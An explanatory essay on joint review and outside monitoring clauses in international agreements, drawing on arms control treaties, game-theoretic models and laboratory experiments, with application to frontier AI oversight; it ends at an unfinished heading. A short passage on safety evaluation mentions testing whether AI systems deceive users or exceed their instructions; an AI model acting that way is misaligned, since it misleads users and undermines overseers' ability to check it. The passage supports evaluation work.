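# Joint review and outside monitoring in international agreements: their effect on compliance and their use for frontier AI

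## What review and monitoring clauses require

Usually no court or police force enforces an agreement between states, so much depends on the checks the parties write into it. A review clause obliges the parties to meet and go over how each has carried out its promises. A monitoring clause gives a part in the checking to a body that is not a party, such as an international agency with its own inspectors. Some agreements have one of these clauses, some have both, and many have neither. The drafters presumably expected such clauses to help, but whether they do, and whether it matters who checks and how soon after signing, are empirical questions.

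The question of what review and monitoring clauses require is old in arms control and environmental diplomacy, and it has recently come up for artificial intelligence (AI). For example, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 for lessons about autonomous weapons.

### Compliance, effectiveness, monitoring and verification

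Compliance is conduct that matches what an agreement requires. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, distinguishes it from implementation, which is the domestic laws and regulations a state adopts in order to comply, and from effectiveness, which is the change in conduct or outcomes that the agreement causes. Simmons notes that a badly designed pollution agreement could achieve high compliance and leave pollution levels much as they were. Suppose that ten states each promise to emit no more than 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year, and that none emits more than 80,000 when it signs. All ten comply from the first day and an inspector would find no violations, but the air would be no cleaner. An agreement can also be effective when a state breaches it. If a state promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 40 per cent because of that promise, it has not complied,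 but the agreement has produced most of the promised cut.

Compliance is also harder to measure than the definition suggests. Simmons points out that nobody knows what denominator to use for a "rate" of compliance, since a state has countless chances to break a rule and does not take them. Many agreements allow several readings of what the parties must do. Governments sometimes act ambiguously on purpose, or fall short despite trying in good faith to comply.

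Monitoring means gathering information about what the parties do, and verification means using that information to judge whether a party has kept a particular obligation. For example, the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement forbids warships to simulate attacks on the other side's ships. A sailor who films a foreign warship swinging its guns towards his own ship is monitoring, and an official who later watches the film and decides whether the manoeuvre was a simulated attack is verifying. Specialists often use "verification" for both steps, but it matters a good deal whether an agreement gives them to different people.

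Two problems, selection and leakage, affect almost all evidence on these clauses. States choose which agreements to join and which clauses to include, so agreements with and without a clause also differ in other ways. Simmons notes a version of this selection problem in research on international rulings, where the governments that submit to a third party's decision are likely to be those already willing to make concessions. Leakage is the shift of prohibited conduct to actors whom the agreement or its monitoring does not reach. If a treaty restricts factories in its member states and the owners move production to a country outside it, the harm continues even though every member complies.

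### From no oversight to outside inspection

Wan and colleagues sort their treaties into four levels of oversight. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight at all. The next three levels are consultation, self-reporting that nobody checks, and compliance that an independent body can confirm. The scale is useful but coarse. Its top level includes both the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet officials inspected each other, and treaties that rely on an international agency. Six arrangements are better for comparing clauses.

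An agreement with no oversight only lists obligations. The parties may still watch one another from outside with their own methods, such as satellites (known as "national technical means"), but they owe each other no explanation of what they see. Under self-reporting, each state declares what it has done, and the value of the declaration depends on the honesty and diligence of whoever fills it in.

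Consultation clauses give a party the right to raise a concern, but their strength depends on their wording. The US-Soviet agreement on notifying missile launches provides for consultations "as mutually agreed" (text posted by the Federation of American Scientists), so a meeting takes place only if both sides want one. The Vienna Document, a set of military transparency measures among European and North American states, is much stricter. According to Raynova (2016), *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, a state worried by unusual troop activity may demand an explanation, the other state must reply within 48 hours, and the first may then request a meeting within a further 48. Wan and colleagues rank consultation below self-reporting, but that ranking looks doubtful when consultation has deadlines like these.

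A joint review is a meeting, required by the agreement, at which the parties examine how they have carried it out. Unlike consultation, it does not require a complaint. A joint review is early if its first session is due soon after the agreement enters into force, typically within about a year.

In party-to-party inspection, one party's officials inspect another party. Some treaties let parties choose how to verify compliance. The 1971 Seabed Arms Control Treaty, which bars nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, allows any party to verify compliance "using its own means", with the help of another party, or through United Nations procedures, according to the text in the East German law gazette (*Gesetzblatt Teil I Nr. 10*, 1972).

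In the last arrangement, an outside agency that is not a party to the agreement helps monitor it. The agency may be an international organisation or a technical institute. An agreement can combine these arrangements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, has both an outside agency and a joint review, though not an early one.

### The clauses in two treaties

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the standard example of early joint review. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another and their aircraft made threatening passes, according to a Federation of American Scientists summary, and the two governments negotiated rules of conduct for their navies. Article IX requires the parties to meet to review implementation "within one year after the date of the signing of this Agreement" and annually after that, or more often if they wish. A separate provision set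 up a committee that had to meet within six months, consider specific measures such as fixed distances between ships, and bring its recommendations to the first review. Raynova reproduces both provisions and counts ten other incidents-at-sea agreements that follow the same model with minor variations.

The first review took place in May 1973, according to the US Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its own forces. There the two sides negotiated a protocol that extended some of the rules to non-military ships. They signed it on 22 May, three days before the year ran out. A review clause can thus be an occasion for repairing an agreement as well as for checking on the parties. (Whether the agreement made the seas safer is a matter for its later history.)

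The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, is reviewed less often. Article VIII of the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, calls for a conference in Geneva five years after entry into force "to review the operation of this Treaty". After that, a majority of the parties can have further conferences convened at five-year intervals.

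Article III of the same treaty is the model of a clause that assigns monitoring to an outside agency. Every party without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, a system of checks on nuclear material, under an agreement that it negotiates with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The safeguards serve "the exclusive purpose of verification of the fulfilment of its obligations" and are meant to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. They cover the relevant nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, whether on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The obligations are unequal, because the article places no such duty on states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

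### The choices inside each clause

Two agreements can both have "a review clause" or "outside monitoring" and have little in common beyond the label.

The date of the first review depends on the length of the interval and the event that starts it. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the interval runs from signature. The U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* gives 25 May 1972 as the date of both signature and entry into force. Under the NPT, the interval runs from entry into force in 1970. *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the conferences, dates the first review to May 1975, nearly seven years after the treaty opened for signature. The NPT's safeguards clause set a much shorter timetable. The original parties had to begin talks with the IAEA within 180 days of entry into force, and the resulting agreements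 had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. Under the treaty's terms, outside monitoring was therefore due within about two years of entry into force, and the first joint review after five.

A review may also be automatic or happen only if someone asks for it. The annual naval meeting needs no request. Under the NPT, only the first conference was automatic, and the parties had to decide in 1995 to continue the conferences every five years, as the United Nations' *2005 NPT Review Conference* explains. The environmental agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States also makes only the first review automatic. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Agreement on Environmental Cooperation* quotes a duty to review within five years, "and thereafter as decided by the Council", the body in which the three governments sit.

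In the Incidents at Sea system, either navy can raise a concern at any time through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Under the US Navy instruction, a commander promptly reports any encounter that may have broken the agreement, and headquarters can raise it with the Russian attaché shortly afterwards, expressly not as a diplomatic protest. A detailed written report follows within fifteen working days, with a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart and, if possible, narrated video, which the instruction describes as by far the most convincing evidence. The file includes alleged violations by both sides and is the basis for discussion at the annual review. The review therefore depends on what the two navies choose to record. According to a later US Navy message, commanders were underreporting incidents, and the incomplete record weakened the American position at the annual consultations.

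When an outside agency does the monitoring, it matters who appoints and pays it, because a state that selects and pays its own inspector has some influence over the result. The NPT names the IAEA as the inspecting agency, so a state under inspection cannot choose another. The treaty has no rule on who pays for safeguards. The IAEA's statute and the agreement that each state negotiates cover such details.

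Allowing the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect is a separate decision from setting what it may see. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ties safeguards to nuclear material. Under that wording, routine checks would not cover a workshop that designs weapon parts but holds no nuclear material. The article also requires that safeguards not hamper a state's economic or technological development, which gives an inspected state an argument against intrusive methods.

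Publishing findings allows legislatures, journalists and other states to respond to them, not just the governments that are party to the agreement. The NPT leaves open whether findings are published, and the naval agreement only provides for passing information through the attachés.

Finally, agreements differ in whether the checking body judges compliance or only reports. An NPT review conference reaffirmed that the IAEA is the "competent authority" for verifying that states meet their safeguards obligations, and said that responses to compliance concerns should go through diplomatic means (text reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). This leaves the states to decide how to respond. Review meetings vary in the same way. Under the naval agreement, they review implementation, whereas the 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military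 activities set up a joint commission whose first listed task concerns compliance.

### Frontier AI and safety evaluation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same system can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a legal letter. A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such systems by training very large neural networks on text, code and images in data centres full of specialised chips. A system at the frontier one year may be unremarkable two years later, so a treaty that listed particular systems would be out of date well before a five-yearly review. Because the developers are mostly companies, a state that joined an agreement would be answering for the conduct of firms under its jurisdiction. Frontier AI overlaps with military AI, the subject of Wan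 and colleagues, who observe that a model built for logistics or surveillance can be turned to targeting.

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities or behaves dangerously. To test a capability, evaluators pick a harmful activity, such as breaking into computer networks, set the system tasks that require the relevant skills, and compare its performance with a threshold or with human experts. To test behaviour, they put the system in situations where it could deceive its users or exceed its instructions, and record what it does. A good result is weaker evidence of safety than a bad result is of danger, because the evaluators may have had too little time or access, or may have prompted the system poorly. In the terms used above, an evaluation is monitoring. It becomes part of verification only when an agreement contains an obligation against which the result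 can be checked, such as a duty not to release a system that exceeds a certain threshold.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No study seems to have isolated the effects of both early joint review and outside monitoring across many treaties, so the evidence has to come from theory, experiments and statistical comparisons. Theory can show under what conditions checking would change a state's calculations and when it would make no difference, but not how often those conditions hold. Experiments can assign a review or an outside monitor at random, which removes the selection problem, but their subjects are usually individuals or firms, so the results may not carry over to governments. Statistical comparisons cover many real treaties and can detect whether a clause is associated with better compliance, though they have more trouble showing that the clause caused it.

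Studies that compare one regime before and after a change in its monitoring hold much of the background constant, though other things may have changed in the same years. Case histories give the most detail about how a review meeting or an inspection led a state to act, but they are also the easiest to select to fit a conclusion. Experience with outside testing of frontier AI can show what an agency could learn about a system, but not whether governments would let the agency inspect it or act on the findings.

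## Theory: why checking might change what states do

Scholars give two main explanations of why states break agreements, and each leads to different expectations about checking. On the enforcement view, a government breaks a promise when it expects to gain from it, and monitoring deters it by making punishment more likely. On the managerial view, most breaches are not deliberate. A government may read an unclear clause differently from its partners, lack the staff or money to carry it out, or need more time. The threat of punishment does little to solve such problems, but a meeting of the parties might.

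### Breaches without bad intent

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out the managerial view, which assumes that states generally comply. They concede that counting cases can prove neither this assumption nor its opposite. One of their arguments is that officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule unless something forces them to reconsider it, and an official who proposes an open violation must work hard to persuade others. They also argue that negotiation fits a treaty, to some degree, to the interests of the states that sign it.

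Chayes and Chayes think deliberate breaches happen but are infrequent. They attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguity, incapacity and delay. In the SALT I agreement on strategic missiles, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use deliberate concealment to impede each other's satellites. The United States then put opaque shelters over missile silos while it worked on them. It could say the shelters were there to protect the work, but they also blocked the satellites' view. The two governments settled the matter in the next treaty, SALT II, which prohibited such shelters.

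The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that states can fail to comply because they are unable to. The parties must report each year how much of these chemicals they consume, but four years after signing only about half had reported fully. A group of experts set up by the parties found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries, and that most of these could not produce the figures without technical help; punishing them would not have changed that.

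If this account is right, an early joint review should be especially useful. The parties could settle the meaning of a clause before each had built a programme around its own reading, and find out who needed help. An outside agency would contribute expertise and assistance more than policing. But Chayes and Chayes point out that large social and economic changes take time, so checking compliance at a single point can mislead. Reviewers in the first year should therefore expect unfinished work and assess whether each party is on course to finish it.

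### The enforcement reply

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually comply with agreements and that enforcement has played little part in this, but they dispute the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. They compare it to the reasoning of a school board member who sees that orchestras in two districts both make few mistakes, though one has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals now plays easier music.

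States likewise choose which treaties they sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break. Downs and colleagues therefore want to compare treaties by "depth", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow treaties offer little reward for cheating and need little enforcement, so good compliance with them is weak evidence of how states would behave under deep ones.

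The disagreement depends largely on how many breaches are intentional. *The Politics of International Oversight* uses a formal model and more than 13,000 cases that the European Commission opened against EU member states between 2003 and 2013 to separate accidental from intentional breaches. Both occurred, but intentional breaches were more common, which counts against the managerial view, at least for the EU. EU law is unusually demanding, however, so the proportions may differ under looser agreements.

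Some episodes fit both the managerial and the enforcement accounts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required certain Soviet radars to stand "on the periphery of the national territory". According to Chayes and Chayes, the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union later built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the American silence had encouraged it. On the managerial view, the parties should have met early to agree on what "periphery" meant, while on the enforcement view, the Soviet Union was testing how much it could get away with. Either way, it would have been better to raise the matter when the first of these radars was built than to wait until Krasnoyarsk.

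The two views differ more over what a review can do on its own. If breaches are deliberate, a meeting where governments describe their own good conduct will deter nobody. The review needs evidence, from an outside agency, national intelligence or another source, and the parties must be prepared to act on it. But Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as arguing that likely discovery deters violations, however likely sanctions are, because it reduces what a violator can expect to gain. Both sides therefore value information, but they disagree about how much punishment is needed alongside it.

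### A repeated game with periodic checks

Downs and colleagues make their case with a repeated game, a model in which the same players face the same choice over and over. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Each gains if both cut their tariffs, and gains more if only the other does. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. In their example, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Permanent punishment (the "grim strategy") can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent. To deter cheating, the punishment must make the cheater lose at least as much as it gained. Deeper treaties need harsher punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

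That example leaves out how often anyone checks, which a simpler game can include. Suppose an agreement is worth b a year to each state while it lasts, and a state that cheats gains an extra g a year. Every k years, a check covers the whole interval since the last one and catches cheating with probability q. If it catches a cheat, the other state ends the agreement for good and the benefits fall to zero. States also care less about the future than the present, so a benefit a year from now counts for δ times as much as the same benefit today, where δ (the "discount factor") lies between 0 and 1.

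A state that cheats for one whole interval collects g in each of k years. Discounted to the start, this is worth

g(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) = g(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ).

Against this, it runs a risk q of losing all the benefits of cooperation after the check. Those benefits are worth b/(1 − δ) at the time of the check and δᵏ times as much at the start of the interval, so the expected loss is qδᵏb/(1 − δ). Compliance pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. The term (1 − δ) cancels, which leaves

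q ≥ (g/b) × (1 − δᵏ)/δᵏ.

The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat in every interval, because after each check that misses the cheating, the state is in its starting position again.

The table below gives the detection probability needed when cheating adds three times the yearly value of the agreement (g/b = 3).

| Years between checks | Needed if δ = 0.9 | Needed if δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
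| 1 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.12 (impossible) | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.08 (impossible) | 0.88 |

With δ at 0.9, a yearly check that catches only one violation in three is just enough to deter cheating, but a perfect check every three years is not. A longer interval gives a cheating state more years of gain and delays its punishment. The last column shows that less frequent checks can deter states that care more about the future, but a check every five years must still catch almost nine violations in ten.

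On these assumptions, regular checks matter more than an early first one. Suppose a treaty has its first review after one year and the rest at five-year intervals. A state with δ at 0.9 might comply until the first review and start cheating the next day. The enforcement case for early joint review therefore depends on whether further reviews follow soon after and whether each has a reasonable chance of exposing a breach. The managerial case depends less on either condition, since a single meeting can settle what a clause means.

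### Where the threat fails

The game assumes that the gains from cheating arrive year by year, but some breaches might bring one decisive gain, such as a weapon that changes the balance of power. With δ at 0.9, all the cooperation that follows a check one year away is worth nine years' benefits today. A state that could gain more than that before the check would cheat even if detection were certain. It might also become strong enough to ignore retaliation. In such cases, checking helps only if it finds the breach early enough for other states to stop it or prepare.

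The threat to end cooperation is the other weak point, because a state that carries it out loses its own b a year. When several states have suffered from a breach, each would prefer that another respond. If the parties act on only half of detected breaches, the chance of punishment is half the chance of detection. A yearly check that detects 80 per cent of breaches would then give a 40 per cent chance of punishment, which still exceeds the 33 per cent required. If the same check took place every two years, 40 per cent would fall well short of the 70 per cent required. Excellent inspection can therefore make up for only a little reluctance to punish.

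Publicity may add to domestic pressure on a government, either for or against compliance. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a post on a working paper by Stephen Chaudoin, describes a model in which an international institution may announce that a government is in breach. The announcement can mobilise those who would gain from compliance, but it can also lead those who profit from the breach to defend it harder. For example, an industry protected by a tariff may lobby more after a ruling against it. The result depends on which side has more at stake and is better organised.

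### False alarms

Real checks sometimes accuse honest parties, a possibility the simple game also leaves out. Suppose that 5 per cent of parties cheat, and that a check detects 80 per cent of cheats but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest parties. Of 1,000 parties, 50 cheat and the check catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest parties. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, are true. The share is this low, even though the check is fairly accurate, because honest parties far outnumber cheats.

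Ending cooperation at every alarm would therefore punish mostly innocent parties. An honest state with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each year has only about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten yearly checks without one. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to lose the agreement anyway has less reason to protect it. In the example with δ at 0.9 and g/b at 3, a 10 per cent false-alarm rate raises the detection rate needed for yearly checks from 33 to about 73 per cent.

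An alarm should therefore lead to questions before punishment. A second check that was equally accurate, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would clear most of the innocent parties. It would flag 32 cheats and nine or ten honest parties among the 135 already flagged, so about 77 per cent of the remaining alarms would be true. Repeating the test will not help if both alarms have the same innocent cause, such as a clause that the party and the inspector read differently. The party then has to explain its reading, and the others have to decide whether to accept it. A joint review lets them do this, so it usefully complements an outside agency even on the enforcement view.

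Seeking clarification can also give a cheating state time to hide evidence or prepare an excuse, and an annual meeting may be much too slow for an urgent alarm. The Vienna Document's 48-hour deadlines for explaining unusual troop activity are better suited to urgent cases. The annual review can then take up whatever the quicker exchange leaves unresolved.

### Who detects a breach and who reports it

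Evidence can also come from sources other than an outside agency. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) explains differences in who monitors treaties by whether the victims of a breach can easily see the harm and who caused it, and by whether their own governments want to protect them. Combining these two factors gives four monitoring arrangements.

| Example | Can victims easily detect a breach? | Do their governments protect them? | Who monitors |
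|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | No | Yes | Treaty organisation |
| Trade | Yes | Usually | Firms detect, governments complain |
| Human rights | Yes | No | Victims and private organisations |
| Environment | Often not | Often not | Private organisations |

A firm that loses sales to an illegal import restriction notices at once and can usually tell which government is responsible. It complains to its own government, which can bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Nobody feels the effects of a secret nuclear programme until there is a test, so states that want to detect one have to pay for monitoring. Dai therefore warns against copying nuclear inspection into other fields without asking whether states there have the same reasons to support it. The theory explains which arrangement states are likely to set up, but it does not show that this arrangement catches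 the most breaches.

Dai's cases also suggest that review meetings are more likely to bring breaches to light when people outside government contribute. The trade regime regularly reviews each member's policies, but this has produced little reliable information on compliance, and one practitioner quoted by Dai says the review does not try to judge whether measures conform to the rules. Formal complaints mostly serve that purpose. In human rights, outsiders have made reviews more useful. Japan's first report to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, in 1980, was vague. Before Japan submitted its second, in 1987, twelve Japanese organisations obtained copies and published their own reports. The International Labour Organization goes further by giving worker and employer representatives seats on the committee that examines governments' reports. Dai credits this arrangement with both deterring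 and correcting misleading reports.

### Monitors with interests of their own

A monitor who finds a breach may not report it. Sanchez and Urpelainen (2014) begin *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions* with the example of hazardous waste that leaves Italy in breach of an international convention, often because criminal networks bribe or blackmail the people who check the shipments. In their formal model, they consider whether a monitor can profit by colluding with a cheating state, what happens if the monitor reports the breach, and how likely others are to catch the monitor if it colludes or neglects its work.

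Monitoring works best in the model when the monitor is rewarded for disclosure and penalized for collusion. Experiments on how auditors are paid test a similar idea among firms. Monitors who care about the agreement's purpose generally do better than neutral bureaucrats. But a monitor who cares about cooperation may stay silent if a report is likely to bring sanctions so harsh that cooperation collapses.

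This is a problem for the grim strategy. Permanent punishment deters most strongly once a breach is public, but it also gives a well-meaning agency the strongest reason to keep the breach quiet. In the earlier game, suppose inspectors find 90 per cent of breaches but report only a third of those. The chance of punishment is then 30 per cent, which is too low to deter a breach even with yearly checks. A milder penalty that the agency is willing to trigger might deter more. *The Politics of International Oversight* finds that the European Commission, which has faced similar choices, is an effective but imperfect enforcer that sometimes drops cases for strategic reasons.

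A self-interested monitor can still be useful. *Endogenous Monitoring in a Partnership Game* models firms that cannot collude because they observe one another too poorly. A monitor offers to collect better information for a fee. If monitoring costs little enough, the firms can then collude, which is also the best outcome for the monitor. Governments that want to cooperate are in much the same position as these firms, so an agency might support an agreement simply because it is paid to report well. However, the monitor in this model commits in advance to collecting the information, whereas an agency might neglect its duties or take bribes.

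### Why states leave monitoring out

Many agreements include little or no monitoring, even though it might make promises more credible. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman 2003) argues that states may leave it out because punishing a breach usually hurts the violator without compensating the other side. A state that breaks a treaty typically loses reputation, which nobody else gains, whereas a company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other party. A clause that exposes breaches makes compliance more likely but increases the loss from each breach that still occurs, and each government knows when it signs that it may be the one in breach.

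Guzman gives a numerical example about a clause for settling disputes, and says the analysis for monitoring would be identical. Two states each receive 5 if both comply and nothing if both break the agreement. Without the clause, they comply half the time, so each receives 2.5 on average. With the clause, each also loses 2 in reputation when they break the agreement. If the clause raises compliance to 60 per cent, each can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, which is less than they would receive without it. If it raises compliance to 70 per cent, each can expect 2.9, and they should include it. The break-even point is about 64 per cent, so in this example a clause can raise compliance by ten percentage points or more and still leave both states worse off.

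The same reasoning can lead states to promise less. Guzman imagines a treaty worth 100 in total, with a 50 per cent chance of a breach that would reduce that value by 30. Its expected value is 85. A weaker version worth 95, with only a 10 per cent chance of the same loss, has an expected value of 92. The parties therefore choose the weaker version, and they comply more often because they have promised less.

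Guzman's argument also implies that states are more likely to accept monitoring when they do not expect to break the agreement. This strengthens the concern about selection, because monitoring clauses may have less effect on compliance than a good record under them suggests.

The argument is weaker where exposure does not automatically damage a state's reputation. If a joint review lets a party show that its breach was accidental and correct it, the loss might fall from 2 to 1. The clause that raised compliance to 60 per cent would then be worth 2.6, slightly more than having no clause. This assumes that milder consequences deter breaches as well as harsher ones, which may not be true of states that cheat on purpose.

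### Monitoring that reveals too much

In arms control, states may refuse inspection for fear of what else the inspectors will see. Inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also learn how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one of which can arm in secret while the other watches. A deal must reveal enough to make secret arming likely to be caught (the transparency requirement). It must also not give the watching state so large a military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal (the security requirement).

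In the model, the parties can make a deal without inspections if the watching state can see enough from outside, with spies or satellites, to deter cheating. Otherwise, they need a level of openness that is high enough to deter cheating but low enough to be safe. If such a level exists, they can make a deal with inspections. If not, no deal is possible, even though both sides would save money by disarming.

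How much inspectors must see depends on what the agreement limits and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and happens at a few large plants, which inspectors can watch without seeing much else. Turning the material into weapons is quick, small-scale work that could be done at many military bases, so inspectors would need access to all of them. A country also loses less by being open if its press already reports on its military than if it keeps such matters secret.

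In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspection reveals nothing that would help the inspecting state militarily, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, that state would learn of any breach at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. This is compatible with the earlier point about decisive gains because the models differ in their timing. In the simple game, the cheat collects its gain before the next check, whereas Coe and Vaynman assume that arming takes effort over many short periods and that the other side can react between them. Their result therefore supports continuous monitoring of slow, visible programmes more than yearly inspections for something a state could do in a month. They allow for missed breaches but not for false alarms, and they assume that inspections cost nothing to run.

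Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow its government. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but the inspections never reassured those who suspected it of hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany. Limits on large warships were more successful because spies could check compliance. In the Cold War, most US-Soviet agreements covered arms that each side could watch from outside. These cases show that the problem recurs, but not how many failed negotiations it explains.

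An outside agency could ease the trade-off if it told the other parties whether a state had complied but kept the details to itself. The inspected state would have to trust the agency to keep them private, and Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors may include spies from the other side. In a joint review, each government decides what to say. This reveals much less, so states should accept it more readily, but it will seldom expose a breach that a party is determined to hide.

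Better technology does not necessarily help because, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out, small satellites and AI can make it easier both to check an agreement and to gather military intelligence. A state may therefore have more to fear from the same inspection. Technology with civilian uses adds another difficulty because states want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian applications (Vaynman and Volpe, *Dual Use Deception*, 2023). An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's warning to AI, where access that reassures a rival could also expose secrets.

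## Experiments on review and outside monitors

Assigning clauses to treaties at random would remove the selection problem, but a researcher would have to persuade dozens of groups of governments to let chance decide whether their treaty had a review clause, and then wait years for the results. A single treaty doesn't offer a comparison either. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) point out in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* that nobody will ever observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement on climate change.

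Researchers have therefore looked for settings where checks can be assigned at random. Some build a small version of an agreement in a laboratory and pay students according to their choices. Others persuade a regulator or an observer organisation to send monitors to randomly chosen places. Occasionally an organisation spreads its monitors almost at random for its own reasons, which gives researchers a "natural experiment".

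### Grading one another's pledges

Under pledge and review, the procedure in the Paris Agreement, each country announces its own contribution and the others later examine it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this procedure in a game with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of five. Each player received 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the chance of this loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100.

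Once a group has passed 50 chips, another red chip is worth 45 cents to each player: 5 cents directly, and 40 cents because the €20 loss becomes less likely. The five players together gain €2.25, but the contributor gives up €1 and gets back only 45 cents, so each player would rather the others paid.

The players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged an amount and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone saw all the figures after each stage. Some groups played only this game. In the others, the players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), and everyone saw each player's average grade. The grades did not affect players' pay. In theory such a review is "cheap talk" and should change nothing, as Barrett (2015) noted in a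 presentation of the project, but earlier experiments had found that people respond to approval and disapproval. The experiment varied when the grading took place.

| When players graded one another | Group targets | Contributions | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pledges, before contributions | Higher | No clear change | 2.1 |
| Between the two contribution stages | No clear change | No clear change | 3.3 |
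| After all contributions | Higher | 19% higher, but inconclusive | 3.6 |

Review raised promises more clearly than it raised contributions. Players proposed targets of about 79 chips on average without review, and about 13 more with the earliest or the latest review. Pledges were also higher under all three versions of review, although the statistical evidence was weaker. The best result for contributions was a 19 per cent increase when grading came last. If review had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 11 times in 100, so the result is only suggestive. If the increase were real, it would reduce the chance of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 per cent.

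Barrett and Dannenberg also found that review affected contributions indirectly. Review led players to propose higher targets, higher targets led to higher pledges, and high pledges led players to expect more of one another and to give more. They found no direct effect of review on contributions. The indirect effect was weaker because some players pledged a lot and gave little. Among the eleven groups that contributed at least 75 chips, only one contained a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had 1.66 such players on average, and others in those groups cut their own contributions once they saw how little these players gave.

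The middle version is the closest to an early joint review, because the players could still change course afterwards. It had no detectable effect on contributions. Contributions were highest where the grades came too late to change anything, so any effect of that review must have come from players knowing it was coming. However, the comparison between dates is weak, because each version had only nine or ten groups, and the groups' contributions under the middle review ranged from 30 to 92 chips. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

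The experiment also tests only one way a review might help. Even the groups without grading knew exactly what everyone had pledged and given, so the experiment measures what open judgement adds to perfect monitoring. The rules were clear and every player was able to pay, so there was no need for a meeting to settle the meaning of a vague clause or find out which party needed technical help. The result therefore counts against relying on peer pressure, but is weak evidence about the managerial case for review.

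### A review with a veto

In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) gave the review more force by letting either player block the pledges. Two players each start with 12 units and pledge some of them to a common fund, which pays each player 0.75 units for every unit in it. Both players then see the pledges and vote. The pledges take effect only if both accept. Otherwise, each receives a fallback payment, which in the simplest version is the 12 units they started with.

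Suppose one player pledges all 12 units and the other only 6. If they both accept, the first ends up with 13.5 and the second with 19.5. If the first player votes no, the first loses 1.5 and the second loses 7.5. A generous player can therefore use the veto to punish a mean one at little loss, while a mean player who vetoes loses much more than the generous one.

Lippert and Tremewan found that such a review made outcomes more efficient whether or not players were uncertain about one another's fallback payments. The theory behind the experiment had predicted that it would do much good only with uncertainty. The improvement lasted best in the simplest version, where it held up for all twenty repetitions, whereas contributions in ordinary games of this kind usually decline as players lose faith in one another.

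Players in this game cannot break their pledges, because accepted pledges take effect automatically. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how much parties pledge, not whether they comply. A joint review would resemble this game only if any party could call off the whole deal when it found another's pledge too low.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

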